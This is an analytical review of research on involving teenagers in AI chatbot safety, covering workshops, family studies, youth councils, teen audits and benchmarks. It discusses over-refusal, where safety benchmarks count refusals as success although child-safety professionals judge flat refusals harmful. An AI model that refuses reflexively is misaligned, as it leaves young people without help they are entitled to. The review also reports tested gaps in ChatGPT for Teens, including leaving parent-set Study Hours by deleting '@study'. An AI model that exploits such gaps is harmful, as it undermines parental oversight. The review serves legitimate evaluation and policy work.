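Students can also easily draw the wrong lesson about which rules work. One student's chatbot kept making things up, so the student told it always to double-check information. The student said this "helped a lot" after seeing the words "double check" in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. But the software had a hidden feature to teach pupils about AI errors, which deliberately made a chatbot's replies wrong for as long as another AI model judged its instructions vague or incoherent. Adding almost any clear rule could have ended these planted errors. The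 student may have concluded that telling a chatbot to be accurate makes it accurate, which is at best partly true. The planted errors may also have lowered the ratings for purpose.

The software also limited what the pupils could ask for. Ozturk and colleagues acknowledge that it had no privacy setting, so a child who thought a trustworthy chatbot should keep secrets had no obvious place to say so. Workshops are more open than questionnaires, but their materials still suggest some answers and leave out others.

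### With a mother in the room

In *Exploring AI Companions Together*, Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026) followed 11 American mothers and their children aged 13 to 15 through four weeks with Character.AI. A study of this length can show how people's use of a chatbot changes, which a single workshop can't. The study, led from the University of Washington, was an investigation by families rather than a design workshop, but it included the sorting step and let teenagers build their own characters.

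After a week of introductions, each pair spent at least ten minutes talking to each of three types of character. The following week, they chose the characters themselves, wrote short stories about a teenager new to the service, and filled in a worksheet of green, yellow and red flags. The teenagers then used Character.AI alone and talked with their mothers for five minutes on the days they used it.

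Families gave green flags to jokes, games and ideas for creative projects. They gave yellow flags to wrong answers about schoolwork, mild teasing, comfort that felt hollow, and the feeling that it was rude to leave in the middle of a conversation. They gave red flags to sexual innuendo, threats, hurtful insults, repeated hearts and love messages, overly personal questions, and emails that urged the user to come back.

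Families also wrote down what to do about each flag, and every plan was something for the user to do: leave quickly with a short excuse, avoid that character, delete the email. That suits a family worksheet, but it puts all the work on the teenager. A designer would have to turn these plans into rules for the product. "Delete the email" would become "Do not email users under 18 to bring them back", and the excuse for leaving would become a rule that characters accept a goodbye. The adults at the everyone.AI workshop had agreed to limit tricks that keep teenagers from leaving, and both rules would fit that limit.

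The teenagers noticed some problems and missed others. A 14-year-old girl noticed that the service warned her when a pirate character discussed rum but not when another character threatened violence, and she guessed that the company was worried about liability. She also thought it was funny when a character encouraged her to drink as much as she could, until her mother pointed out how odd that was. Another mother was unsettled by how long her son took to notice that a conversation had become sexual. A 14-year-old boy told his character to reply only "zzz", but it kept talking. He learned much the same lesson about rules as the pupils in the chatbot-building workshops.

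The mothers' presence probably influenced the results. One 13-year-old said he felt able to insult the characters only when he was alone. Several teenagers said using the service together was more fun than using it alone, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that companies design companions for shared use. But *What Parents Can See* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, found that emotional support was the benefit teenagers named most prominently and the use least visible to parents. Teenagers are unlikely to try using a companion for emotional support when their mother is beside them and a researcher will collect screenshots.

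Sixteen families started the study and five dropped out. Ten of the remaining 11 had household incomes of at least $100,000, and only one teenager had used an AI companion before. The study is decent evidence of how newcomers in well-off, trusting families explore a companion, but not of what a lonely 15-year-old who has confided in one for a year would want changed.

### A two-hour format for schools

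In *A Seat at The Table*, Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) used a simpler format that others could copy. They held sessions with 87 pupils aged 15 to 18 from five Irish schools. The sessions were about the algorithms that choose what people see on services such as TikTok and Instagram, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy. They propose the format as a way to consult teenagers under the EU's Digital Services Act, which encourages large platforms to involve affected groups when they assess risks but doesn't explain how.

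Most sessions took place in the pupils' own classrooms. After a ten-minute introduction, the class spent 90 minutes on six scenarios, each with a short video. Pupils sat with friends at tables of about five to seven, with a facilitator and a note-taker. They thought about each scenario alone, discussed it, and wrote their responses on sticky notes in their assigned colour. Facilitators then had 15 minutes to present each table's answers to the class before a five-minute debrief.

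The pupils made fairly specific demands:

- age checks that are harder to evade, without having to send a passport to a company
- a quicker way to report content, with an answer about what happened to the report
- a way to tell the algorithm what they like and dislike, with a visible effect
- filters for nudity, violence and discriminatory material
- a "non-negotiable" timer that closes the app

Participants also considered who would benefit from changes to the design. One 16-year-old pointed out that a suggested change would make the app more addictive, which would benefit its developers.

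The timer shows how a demand can change when researchers turn it into a recommendation. Pupils wanted an enforced limit because they found the existing reminders easy to dismiss, and one note called TikTok's time warning "performative". Nyhan and colleagues keep much of this idea by recommending protections that are "difficult to bypass". But they also recommend a message that tells users what they have mostly been watching and asks whether it is time for a change. They wanted to help teenagers reflect without forcing them off the app, which is a reasonable aim. However, the message resembles the reminders the pupils had complained about, and a platform could adopt it without the timer and still say it had followed a study of teenagers.

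Facilitators can also influence the answers. At one table, a facilitator asked whether the algorithm wants to manipulate users, and four pupils answered in turn: yes, yes, "kinda", yes. They might not have used the word "manipulate" without the prompt. Four of the six scenarios also described something going wrong, such as losing an hour to scrolling or seeing an upsetting video, and only one described a useful recommendation. This probably helps explain why the discussions were mostly about harm. Other answers are too specific to have come from the adults. One table of girls described how TikTok's recommendations had gone from ideas for dresses to pornography.

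Teachers helped choose the classes, and pupils with significant mental health or cognitive needs did not have to take part. That protected them from distress, but it may have excluded some of the pupils most harmed by recommendations. Several sessions ran out of time for presenting the answers to the class, and some pupils got tired, so fewer scenarios would probably have worked better.

The workshop format has advantages for a regulator or a company. The workshops took place during school hours, so attendance was high, and the pupils liked the setting. One said she would take part through school but not through a company. Another preferred to give feedback as a group because an individual might feel responsible for whatever changed. But many doubted that their feedback would make a difference, and one boy said users were just a number in the platforms' systems.

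### What teenagers, parents and experts want

Adults also have demands for chatbots. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, whom they call experts. A relevant degree was enough to qualify, and parents who qualified were counted as experts. Each participant reviewed excerpts drawn from a set of 253 Character.AI conversations donated by 11 users aged 13 to 21. The researchers didn't interview these young users about what should change.

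A comparison with teenagers therefore has to combine studies that asked different questions about different products. With that caution, the main positions look like this:

| Question | Teenagers | Parents | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should parents see? | Welcome some help from parents, but value confidentiality | Many want alerts about sex, drugs and bullying as well as self-harm | Alerts in a crisis only |
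| Should a chatbot give emotional support? | Yes, and most prefer a friendly style | Yes, but it shouldn't become a friend | Yes, as a step towards human help |
| How should it refuse? | Little evidence | Redirect gently | Redirect gently and ask questions |

Privacy causes the sharpest conflict. Parents in the interviews tended to treat one mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange as a high risk, while experts looked for a pattern over time. This helps to explain why they disagreed about alerts, since a parent who thinks a single sentence can be dangerous will want to know about it at once. Several experts worried that teenagers would stop being open with a chatbot that reported to their parents, and one doubted that parents could do much to regulate the behaviour.

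The parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* also mostly put safety before privacy. But some imagined monitoring in less detail as their children grew up, so that an older child could ask a chatbot about something sensitive without a parent reading it. This is close to the principle of evolving capacities.

The Irish pupils wanted parents to be involved, as long as this respected their independence, and some thought parents needed lessons about AI. On Reddit, however, teenagers complained about the lack of confidentiality when they used AI companions for something like therapy, a risk that parents in *What Parents Can See* did not raise. These findings are compatible, since a teenager can accept a parent limiting their time on an app and still object to the parent reading what they told it. Product designers often group both powers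 under "parental controls", but a workshop could ask about them separately.

*Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine online workshops with 32 young Australians about Mia, a mental health chatbot that the same team had originally built for professionals. The participants were aged 18 to 30, so none was a minor. They wanted to control who could see their conversations, but accepted that clinicians should see summaries and warnings that the AI drew from them.

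I expect the same solution to work less well for parents, even though the parents and experts Yu and colleagues interviewed also preferred alerts with context and advice to raw transcripts.

Unlike a clinician, a parent has no professional duty of confidentiality. A one-line summary that mentions sexuality could reveal what a 14-year-old wanted to keep private.

Participants agreed more about emotional support. The parents and experts thought a chatbot could usefully listen to a teenager who needed to vent, but shouldn't act as a therapist or present itself as a real friend. The young adults in the Mia workshops similarly wanted a guide that was warm without being a companion. Most of the adolescents whom Kim and colleagues tested preferred a chatbot that talked like a friend, so younger users may want more closeness. But the families on Character.AI gave red flags to streams of hearts and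 love messages. Teenagers may want warmth and still find too much of it unpleasant. A workshop could explore this by asking them to cross out the sentences that go too far.

Adults have said much more than teenagers about refusals. Parents and experts disliked flat refusals, which they thought could frustrate teenagers or send them elsewhere. They preferred what Yu and colleagues call "soft stops", where the character changes direction within the story. One participant suggested that a romantic scene with Percy Jackson, the children's book hero, could end with him buttoning his shirt and leaving the bedroom. OpenAI's rules for teenagers wouldn't have allowed that scene to begin. Soft stops seem better suited to subjects that are acceptable up to a point than to those a chatbot should avoid altogether.

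Cha and colleagues have a related concern that some safety tests too readily treat a young person's question as one a chatbot shouldn't answer. Teenagers could help a lot here by reading five ways of declining the same request, explaining which ones would make them try another chatbot, and writing a sixth.

### Bringing developers into the workshop

Workshop findings are most likely to influence a product when the same people run the workshops and build the product. Poulsen and colleagues revised the interface of Mia, a chatbot, between workshops in response to young people's feedback. Participants had asked for a clear introduction to what the chatbot does, how it reasons and what happens to their data. New participants tested the later versions, so those who had complained didn't necessarily get to judge whether the changes fixed the problem.

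The studies with minors had no such connection to the products they discussed. Nyhan and colleagues gave their findings to teachers at the participating schools, but don't mention any platform taking part. The families' flags concerned a service the researchers didn't control. Character.AI introduced new restrictions for under-18s while that study was still running. The paper came out in June 2026, about seven months after the company ended open-ended chat for minors, which was too late to influence that decision, though the findings may help designers of other companions.

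The everyone.AI workshop had the opposite problem. Teenagers elsewhere worked through scenarios with researchers, but here experts did so with companies' product, safety and design teams, who could change a chatbot. One of the talks was about youth voices, but Neugnot-Cerioli lists no teenagers among the groups that took part.

Organisers of a chatbot workshop could bring the two groups together in stages, as the Los Angeles programme with Meta did, and invite a developer once the teenagers have drafted their requirements.

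The developer could then explain which demands are impossible and which involve a trade-off. The Irish pupils wanted stricter age checks without handing over a passport. Software can estimate a user's age instead, as ChatGPT does, but it can make mistakes and may need to analyse how people use the service. Some teenagers might then prefer to show a passport, perhaps to an independent service that tells the company only whether they are over 18. Others might prefer weaker checks. Either answer would be more useful to a company than the original wish, because the teenagers would have chosen between options it could build.

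## Turning young people's judgements into model behaviour

If teenagers choose between two kinds of age check, a company can build the one they chose. Their judgements about what a chatbot should say are harder to use, because a language model generates each reply from patterns it learned in training, and its developer can only make some kinds of reply more likely than others. Several people have to reinterpret a teenager's opinion before it can influence the replies, and any of them can change or drop it.

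### Six steps from an opinion to a reply

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a company that she once wrote to its chatbot late at night because she felt lonely. It sent her a helpline number and nothing else, which she took as a brush-off. Her complaint could change the chatbot's replies in six steps:

1. **Concern.** Somebody records what she objected to, which was the number on its own.
2. **Rule.** A policy team writes an instruction that covers other teenagers too: "When a user under 18 says they are lonely, give a helpline and offer to help them contact someone they know."
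3. **Example conversations.** The team collects or invents messages to which the rule should apply. These include awkward ones, such as a boy who says he has no friends to write to.
4. **Labels.** People read possible replies and mark which ones follow the rule, or which of two replies is better. In doing so they decide what the rule means where its wording is vague.
5. **Training or filtering.** In training, the developer adjusts the model so that it produces more replies like those with good labels. A filter leaves the model as it is, and separate software checks the messages and blocks or replaces some of them.
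6. **Test.** Testers send new messages to the finished product and count how often its replies follow the rule.

A developer in a hurry can skip the middle steps and put the rule in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Filters vary too, and *CR4T* (2026) describes one that rewrites both unsafe replies and bare refusals into safer guidance. With this filter, the girl might receive a suggestion about whom to talk to along with the helpline number.

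A mistake at an early step carries through to the end. If the note-taker wrote "wants a warmer tone", the company could carry out the other five steps perfectly and still produce a kinder sentence in front of the same number.

### Where young people have taken part

Young people have mostly contributed at the first step, by raising concerns in surveys, councils and workshops, although adults often choose the subject. For the everyone.AI project, Neugnot-Cerioli consulted companies, experts and young people, but began with questions that product teams were already asking, such as how human a chatbot should seem. This made the answers easier for companies to use, but any concern that no product team shared had to be added later.

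Adults wrote every published behaviour policy for minors discussed so far. The pupils who wrote rules for their own small chatbots are the nearest thing to an exception, but no company used those rules.

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected example conversations from 11 teenagers and four young adults in the United States, who were asked to export their chats from services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. Participants chose what to share, and their 344 conversations contained 3,999 short exchanges. An AI model wrote further conversations to cover risks that were rare or missing in these chats. The AI-written conversations make up about two-thirds of the final collection, YAIR, which has 12,449 exchanges.

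Three researchers, rather than the young donors, labelled the exchanges the donors had shared. One had a doctorate in youth digital safety, one had a doctorate in AI, and the third was an undergraduate who had worked on AI ethics. They marked 918 of the 3,999 real exchanges as unsafe and added seven kinds of risk that kept turning up in the chats, including "GAI Providing Relationship Advice" (GAI is generative AI). A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot how to apologise to a girlfriend may see no danger in getting an answer. The researchers may be right that there is a risk, but a teenager among the labellers could have questioned that judgement. In the separate study of companion chatbots, Yu and colleagues likewise had parents and experts, not the young users, rate each risk as low, medium or high.

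The YouthSafe team then trained a filter on the labels. Its F1 score was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the best existing filter and 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation service, which OpenAI hadn't built to detect most of these risks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged exchanges that are labelled risky with the share of exchanges labelled risky that the filter flags. Because both shares depend on the labels, a filter could score 1.0 and still block conversations that most teenagers consider harmless, or miss something that only teenagers would recognise as cruel.

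In the published work, only adults have carried out the training and filtering, which require engineers and access to the model. Teenagers have been more involved in testing, the last step. Google's youth panels tried Gemini before its release to teenagers, and researchers have studied teenagers as auditors in some detail.

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18. For most of the risks in those studies, researchers had only proposed protections. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured how well the software worked rather than whether it prevented harm. Saha and colleagues also cite an earlier review of generative AI, which found that researchers often define safety through adults' views and technical signals and pay less attention to young people's experience.

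### What teenage auditors found

An AI audit tests a system with many inputs to infer how it behaves in general. In *Youth as Peer Auditors*, Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues (2024) tried this with 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 at an American science centre. Over two weeks, the teenagers built small applications that recognised drawings, sounds or movements, and then swapped them. The makers of each application wrote a factsheet about what it should do. The auditors tried to make it fail, recorded what they had expected and what had happened, and wrote a report. New auditors took over every five minutes so that a variety of people tested each project.

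They found that a basketball game misread the moves of players six feet or taller, and that a fighting game worked well only in front of a plain white wall. Makers can easily miss such faults if they are all of average height and test in the same room.

The researchers also interviewed the teenagers before and after the workshop, using image classifiers with deliberate faults and an image generator. The teenagers named an average of 6.9 possible problems each with the data or the model's design before the workshop and 12.8 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the second interview appears to have used different faulty classifiers, so some of the rise may have come from practice or easier faults. No experts did the same tasks.

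In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, the 17 teenagers tested a commercial image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in Google's search bar in one two-hour session. They first tried to get each system to produce something wrong, objectionable or harmful, then tried again after a 15-minute lesson on bias. Next, they used a tool that shows the results of two prompts side by side and wrote reports on what they found.

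Some of the young people's best findings came from their hobbies. A girl who crochets could tell that the stitches in a generated picture were impossible to make, and another knew enough about sharks to see that the generator had drawn the wrong species. Two teenagers at separate tables tried the term "brain rot", which one of them said only people her age use. An adult tester might not have thought to try it, or known whether the result was right.

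The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a teenager claimed to have broken a system, and they saw harm in 19 of the 20 reports, so the rate of false alarms was low. But the researchers had taught the teenagers what harmful bias looks like, and they read the teenagers' reasons before judging their claims. The number of problems the teenagers missed is also unknown, because no expert team audited the same systems for comparison.

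The lesson changed what the teenagers looked for. Prompts about race, gender and other kinds of identity rose from 11% of all prompts to 48%, while fact-checking prompts fell from 17% to 5% and prompts about teenage trends from 11% to 8%. Professional auditors already study stereotypes a great deal, so the lesson made the teenagers better at a job that a company can hire adults to do. It may also have led them to write fewer prompts about subjects such as crochet and sharks.

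*Learning AI Auditing*, a 2025 study by Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, comes closest to a measured comparison with experts. Fourteen teenagers, again aged 14 and 15, audited the image model behind Effect House, TikTok's tool for making filters. Two boys had noticed that the prompt "basketball player" turned people in photographs Black, while "tennis player" turned one woman White. A researcher combined this observation with other teenagers' ideas to form the hypothesis that the model reinforces stereotypes about who does which job.

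The group tested 25 occupations, with four prompts for each and 12 photographs for each prompt, which makes 1,200 tests. Small teams then chose which occupations to analyse, covering 13 in all. Afterwards, three researchers coded the whole set.

| What the altered pictures showed | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
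| Fast food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

Each occupation had 48 pictures, so the two results for carpenters could differ by a single picture. The gap for priests is about eight pictures. The pair who counted priests sorted everyone into male or female, while the researchers also allowed "ambiguous", which may explain part of the gap. The expert standard was also unreliable in places. When the researchers first tried to code changes in skin tone, they agreed with one another only about half the time, and they replaced that category with a broader one.

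Five of the six teams also looked at age, which wasn't in the hypothesis and which professional audits seldom cover. The researchers then checked and found that the model altered age most. Signs of age changed in 47% of the pictures, while the person's apparent race changed in 13%.

So teenagers with a good deal of help can read audit results about as well as experts, and can notice something the experts hadn't planned to measure. The study doesn't show whether they would choose equally good tests alone. The researchers supplied the photographs and the final wording of the hypothesis, and they coded the teenagers' data instead of running their own audit. All three studies also dealt mainly with pictures, search results or simple classifiers. Deciding whether a reply would comfort a lonely 15-year-old takes a different kind of judgement and is much harder than checking a picture of a carpenter.

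An audit report also has to reach the people who write rules and labels. The teenagers in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* mostly wanted their reports to go to the developers. They suggested grouping similar reports and ranking them by how harmful users thought the problem was. One teenager, however, expected companies to ignore the reports because "they just want money".

### Who decides what a safe reply is

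Adults have provided most of the judgements about chatbot replies to young people in trouble. In August 2026, Cha and colleagues published interviews with child-safety professionals about such replies. They took more care than most to make the cases realistic, starting from records of abused and neglected children and of children who had died after being harmed on social media. An AI model turned these records into 100 scenarios, and the researchers kept 12. For each, they chose two real chatbot replies that differed, for instance because one refused to answer. The professionals then considered whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same.

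Many of the young people thought a refusal could do harm. One said that a child who has always heard "there's nobody you can lean on" would take a refusal as confirmation and might stop looking for help. They preferred replies that asked a question before giving advice and then led the child towards a person. Most saw the chatbot's proper role as connecting the child with human help. They also disliked long replies, which a distressed child would stop reading after the first paragraph.

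A reply could also be dangerous without containing anything prohibited. In one scenario, a young person who has just failed a test asks where to find high bridges. A reply listing bridges would pass a filter that looks only for prohibited content.

The professionals didn't always agree. When a chatbot told a child to talk to their mother, one professional approved and another thought it could be very dangerous in that child's situation. Such disagreements are hard to turn into labels, because a label normally records one right answer. Cha and colleagues suggest that the chatbot ask about the circumstances instead of guessing. The disagreement would then lead to a better rule, though a chatbot that asks many personal questions also collects a lot of personal information.

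Developers and researchers usually measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test messages with a standard for marking the replies. Many benchmarks for young users count a refusal as a success, whereas the professionals often considered it a failure. Cha and colleagues give an example from MinorBench, a set of 299 test items about children. One item is a question about what happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party. It was included as a question that a classroom chatbot perhaps shouldn't answer, but a teenager on the way to a party has a good reason to ask it.

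*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Twelve American clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17 and helped develop 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review. The criteria penalise missed chances to help as well as harmful replies. An AI model then played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, so the chatbot had to respond to a user who revealed things slowly, turned down help or argued. A second AI model marked the replies.

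Teenagers had only an indirect part in the benchmark by Mock and colleagues, who cite earlier research in which teenagers named emotional dependency, bad health advice and excessive agreement as risks. The benchmark covers all three. But clinicians wrote the teenager's opening messages, software generated the rest, and clinicians judged whether the result sounded like a teenager. They rated the chosen model "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments. When Mock and colleagues compare their benchmark with six others, they record whether clinicians wrote the scenarios but not whether young people had any role.

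Clinicians are the right people to write a scenario about suicide, and exposing minors to such conversations would be hard to justify. But clinicians are no better placed than teenagers to judge whether a 14-year-old would really text the way the scenario has them texting. Teenagers could check the style of milder conversations, and researchers could apply their corrections to the severe ones.

### How 200 teenagers choose one reply

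If teenagers did provide labels, somebody would still have to combine them. In this invented example, a company shows 200 teenagers a message from a lonely user who can't sleep. It asks each of them to choose the best of three replies:

- A gives a helpline number only.
- B gives a helpline number and offers help with writing to a friend.
- C keeps chatting and doesn't refer the user to anyone.

Of the 200, 160 use chatbots occasionally and 40 use them daily.

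| Reply | Occasional users | Daily users | All votes pooled | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 (50%) | 4 (10%) | 84 | 30% |
| B | 64 (40%) | 18 (45%) | 82 | 42.5% |
| C | 16 (10%) | 18 (45%) | 34 | 27.5% |

A wins by two votes if the company simply counts everyone. If it gives the two groups equal weight, B wins easily. Both results come from the same formula, in which *w* is the weight of the daily users:

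score of a reply = *w* × (its share among daily users) + (1 − *w*) × (its share among occasional users)

Counting everyone equally sets *w* at 0.2, because daily users are a fifth of the sample. Weighting the two groups equally sets it at 0.5, which gives B a score of 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 40% = 42.5%, and A a score of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. B overtakes A when *w* passes two-ninths, or about 0.22, so a slightly larger share of daily users in the sample would have reversed the pooled result.

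The right weight depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know what teenagers in general think, each teenager should count once. But daily users will probably receive far more of the replies, which is a reason to give them more weight. A company that trains a model on each teenager's answer as one example has set *w* at 0.2, perhaps without noticing, and can't correct this later unless it recorded how often each teenager used chatbots.

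Giving daily users more weight also raises C's score, from 17% in the pooled count to 27.5%. If only daily users counted, C would tie with B. Some daily users may like C because they already depend on the chatbot. Suppose a safety minimum requires a route to human help whenever a minor says they are lonely. C doesn't offer one, so the company removes it, whatever the value of *w*, and picks the highest-scoring reply that remains.

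The company should remove C before the vote. If it discards C's 34 votes afterwards, A still wins the pooled count by 84 to 82. If it offered only A and B, those 34 teenagers would have to choose between them, and B would win if at least 19 preferred it. That seems likely, since people who want the chatbot to keep talking would probably rather have help with a message than just a number. Asking everyone to rank the replies would give the company the same information without a second vote.

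### When the product doesn't follow the rule

A chatbot may still not follow a rule that young people helped set. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots to measure how much a written instruction helps. Some conversations included a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the prompt and 24.9% with it.

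The average hides a large difference between subjects. With the prompt, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But with or without it, the chatbots failed about half the time (52%) when a teenager only hinted at suicide, and about three times in four when self-harm came up. It is probably easier for a model to follow an instruction to be less clingy than to notice a hint. Without the prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points after the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit.

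These tests used developers' interfaces to the models, so they left out the filters, alerts and age checks of a consumer product. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the consumer product itself, running a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, the institute confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode and sent the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all. Comparing the two sets of results should show what the teen mode changed.

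Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Others failed, and a few results were worse than before the launch. The failures, published on 7 October, happened in different parts of the product:

- **Replies.** ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought necessary. It also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms.
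- **Alerts.** Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts newly linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them.
- **Age.** Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.
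- **Homework.** A teenager could leave the Study Hours a parent had set by deleting "@study" from the start of a message.

When software fails to recognise that a user is a minor, consulting teenagers about the rules can achieve less. Even a well-worded rule for under-18s does not help a 13-year-old whom the software treats as an adult.

The institute also found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend to teenagers who treat it as a person. OpenAI's Under-18 Principles forbid the model to suggest that it has feelings for a teenager. Talking like a friend is broader and vaguer than that, so a chatbot could be chatty and affectionate without breaking the rule. Labels from teenagers would be useful here, because whether a chatbot sounds like a friend depends partly on how its words come across to them.

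OpenAI rejected the findings. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company argued that most of the testing may have taken place before it finished activating parental controls, which would make the results inaccurate. This is a reasonable objection to the finding on alerts. Older accounts produced alerts and new ones did not, which would be expected if the controls took time to start working, but also if alerts depend on a long history. Dated logs from both sides could settle the matter.

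The objection doesn't explain the other failures nearly as well. Parental controls have little to do with whether ChatGPT refers a suicidal teenager to a crisis line, or whether it moves a self-declared 13-year-old out of the adult version. OpenAI also said only that the testing "may have" come too early. The finding on missed referrals stands unless OpenAI shows that the accounts lacked the teen mode altogether.

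The test also has limits. Torney, who heads AI assessments at the institute, concedes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a researcher with a test account isn't a teenager using the product in daily life. Staff and child-safety experts at the institute hold the conversations and review the replies. A full assessment can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time it appears. Torney also asks who checks the standard, since a set of criteria that looks thorough may contain only one team's opinions. Teenagers also keep finding new slang and new ways around the limits.

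Teenagers could keep the slang up to date by writing everyday messages for the testers to send.

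## Whether young people's input changed products and rules

Other teenagers benefit from young people's input only if it changes a product or rule, whether that input is writing test messages, sitting on a council or redrafting an alert to parents. Organisations often say that such changes have happened. Their evidence ranges from a description of a meeting that went well to a randomised trial, so their claims need to be sorted by strength of evidence before anyone relies on them.

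### Five levels of evidence

From weakest to strongest, the evidence can be:

1. Consultation: the organisation asked young people for their views.
2. Published advice: outsiders can read what the young people recommended.
3. Claimed influence: the organisation says the advice changed something.
4. Recorded change: a dated record links a particular piece of advice to a particular change.
5. Measured benefit: somebody measured the effect of the change and found that it helped users.

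Suppose a youth council tells a chatbot company in March that everyone dismisses its break reminder, and the company replaces the reminder in June. The March minutes and the June release notes would document this as a recorded change. If the company gave the new reminder to a random half of its teenage users, and they stopped using the chatbot earlier at night than the other half, the change would also have a measured benefit.

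A recorded change is good evidence of influence but not proof, because the company may already have decided in January to replace the reminder. Its plans from before the meeting would show whether it had, but companies seldom publish those. The levels also don't have to come in order. A company can claim that advice had influence without publishing any of it, and many workshops have published advice that nobody has acted on.

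### TikTok's claims for its council

TikTok has made the most specific claims about its youth council's influence of any company with such a council. In March 2024, three months after the council first met, the company said that members had already influenced a US media literacy campaign on misinformation and AI-generated content. It didn't identify anything the members had suggested, and the claim concerned a publicity campaign rather than a product or a rule. Engadget reported the claim but thought it unclear how much influence, if any, the council would have over TikTok's policies. Looking back on the council's first year, Blum-Ross lists several tools that members reviewed but doesn't name any changes to them or mention the campaign.

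TikTok's Well-being Missions are short tasks that earn users a badge for habits such as keeping to a screen-time limit. In July 2025, TikTok said it had drawn on existing research, guidance from the Youth Council and conversations with experts to create them (TikTok, 2025). Because TikTok credits all three together, outsiders can't tell what the teenagers contributed. Manila Bulletin's *TikTok launches new trust and safety tools* (2025) gives the same credit in almost the same words, so it doesn't count as a second source.

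In November 2025 TikTok announced a Sleep Hours Mission, in which people who stay off the app at night grow a "Well-being tree" over eight weeks. TikTok says "this idea" came from the council's input at a summit in London, but it is unclear whether the council thought of the mission or only the tree. The difference matters because the tree is decoration, while a mission that keeps teenagers off the app at night could affect their sleep.

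The same announcement quotes Tomáš Čermák, a 19-year-old council member, who describes the new Time and Well-being space as a personal project that TikTok brought to life. This is the best evidence from any of the company councils, because a named participant confirms the claim and anyone can look at the feature. It still doesn't amount to a recorded change, because TikTok chose the quotation and hasn't published the original proposal or its date. The announcement also quotes Vicki Harrison, a youth mental health specialist at Stanford, who praises TikTok for acting on the council's feedback. Harrison sits on another of TikTok's advisory councils.

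TikTok reports that in early testing more people returned to the new space than to the old screen-time menu. People may simply find it nicer to visit because it has a journal, breathing exercises and a rain-sound generator. The test result doesn't show that anyone slept longer or used TikTok less.

Most of the well-being measures that TikTok listed for Amnesty International in 2025 predate Amnesty's report of November 2023. The council first met a month after that report, so it can't have prompted those measures, though it could have prompted the features of November 2025.

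### Other companies' claims

Snap says its first American council gave feedback on My Reports and on The Keys, its safety programme for teenagers and families, but it doesn't name any change to either. It summarises what the teenagers argued at their final event, including that reporting tools should be easy to find and that companies should explain that reports are confidential. Because this advice is public, outsiders could check whether Snap has followed it.

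Roblox's council helped to write a plain-language guide, which is stronger evidence of influence than a claim, but the guide explains the rules without changing them. When a council member says that feedback affected a launch but doesn't name the feature, the influence is only claimed. Discord's council began its term in September 2026 and has had little time to produce results.

In their public accounts, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI do not name any change in how a model responds that came from a minor. Google reported that youth panels tested Gemini before teenagers with school accounts got access, but this shows only that it consulted them. Microsoft has published a short summary of its council's views, and OpenAI's teen council is two months old.

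No outsider appears to have checked these companies' records to confirm that a council changed a product or rule. Journalists have repeated the claims, sometimes sceptically, and partner organisations have welcomed them, but neither group had access to the councils' minutes.

### Testing companies' accounts against their own documents

Lawsuits have made some of those records public, but not the minutes of youth councils. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares what Snap and YouTube told European regulators about risk in 2025 with internal documents and testimony from American court cases. Chapman and Steinberg work at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University.

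Snap's European assessment lists Family Center, the company's set of tools for parents, among its protections. According to an internal discussion that Chapman and Steinberg quote, the original goal was a feature that Snap could "point regulators, interested parents, and press to". Plaintiffs allege that fewer than 0.33% of Snap's teenage users were enrolled. That figure deserves some caution because the exhibit behind it is sealed and the filing gives no period for it. But Snap's assessment doesn't report how many families use Family Center, and reporting that number would be the obvious way to rebut the allegation.

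Snap's head of user research testified that her team had never studied mental health and that the company had never researched addiction or anxiety among its users. Snap does survey people about their well-being across several platforms, and it tells regulators that over 90% of its users feel happy, connected and comfortable on Snapchat. Neither measure could show that a particular tool helped. If the testimony is accurate, Snap would have had no research of its own to show whether following any mental health advice from its council worked.

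A Streak counts the days in a row on which two users have sent each other Snaps, and it ends if either of them misses a day. Snap's own research in 2018 found that minors took Streaks extremely seriously because of social pressure, and an engineering document described the result as a compulsive pattern of behaviour. Streaks are missing from the 2025 European assessment. Snap had learned about the problem from research on its young users six years before its first youth council, so it apparently lacked a reason to act rather than the knowledge.

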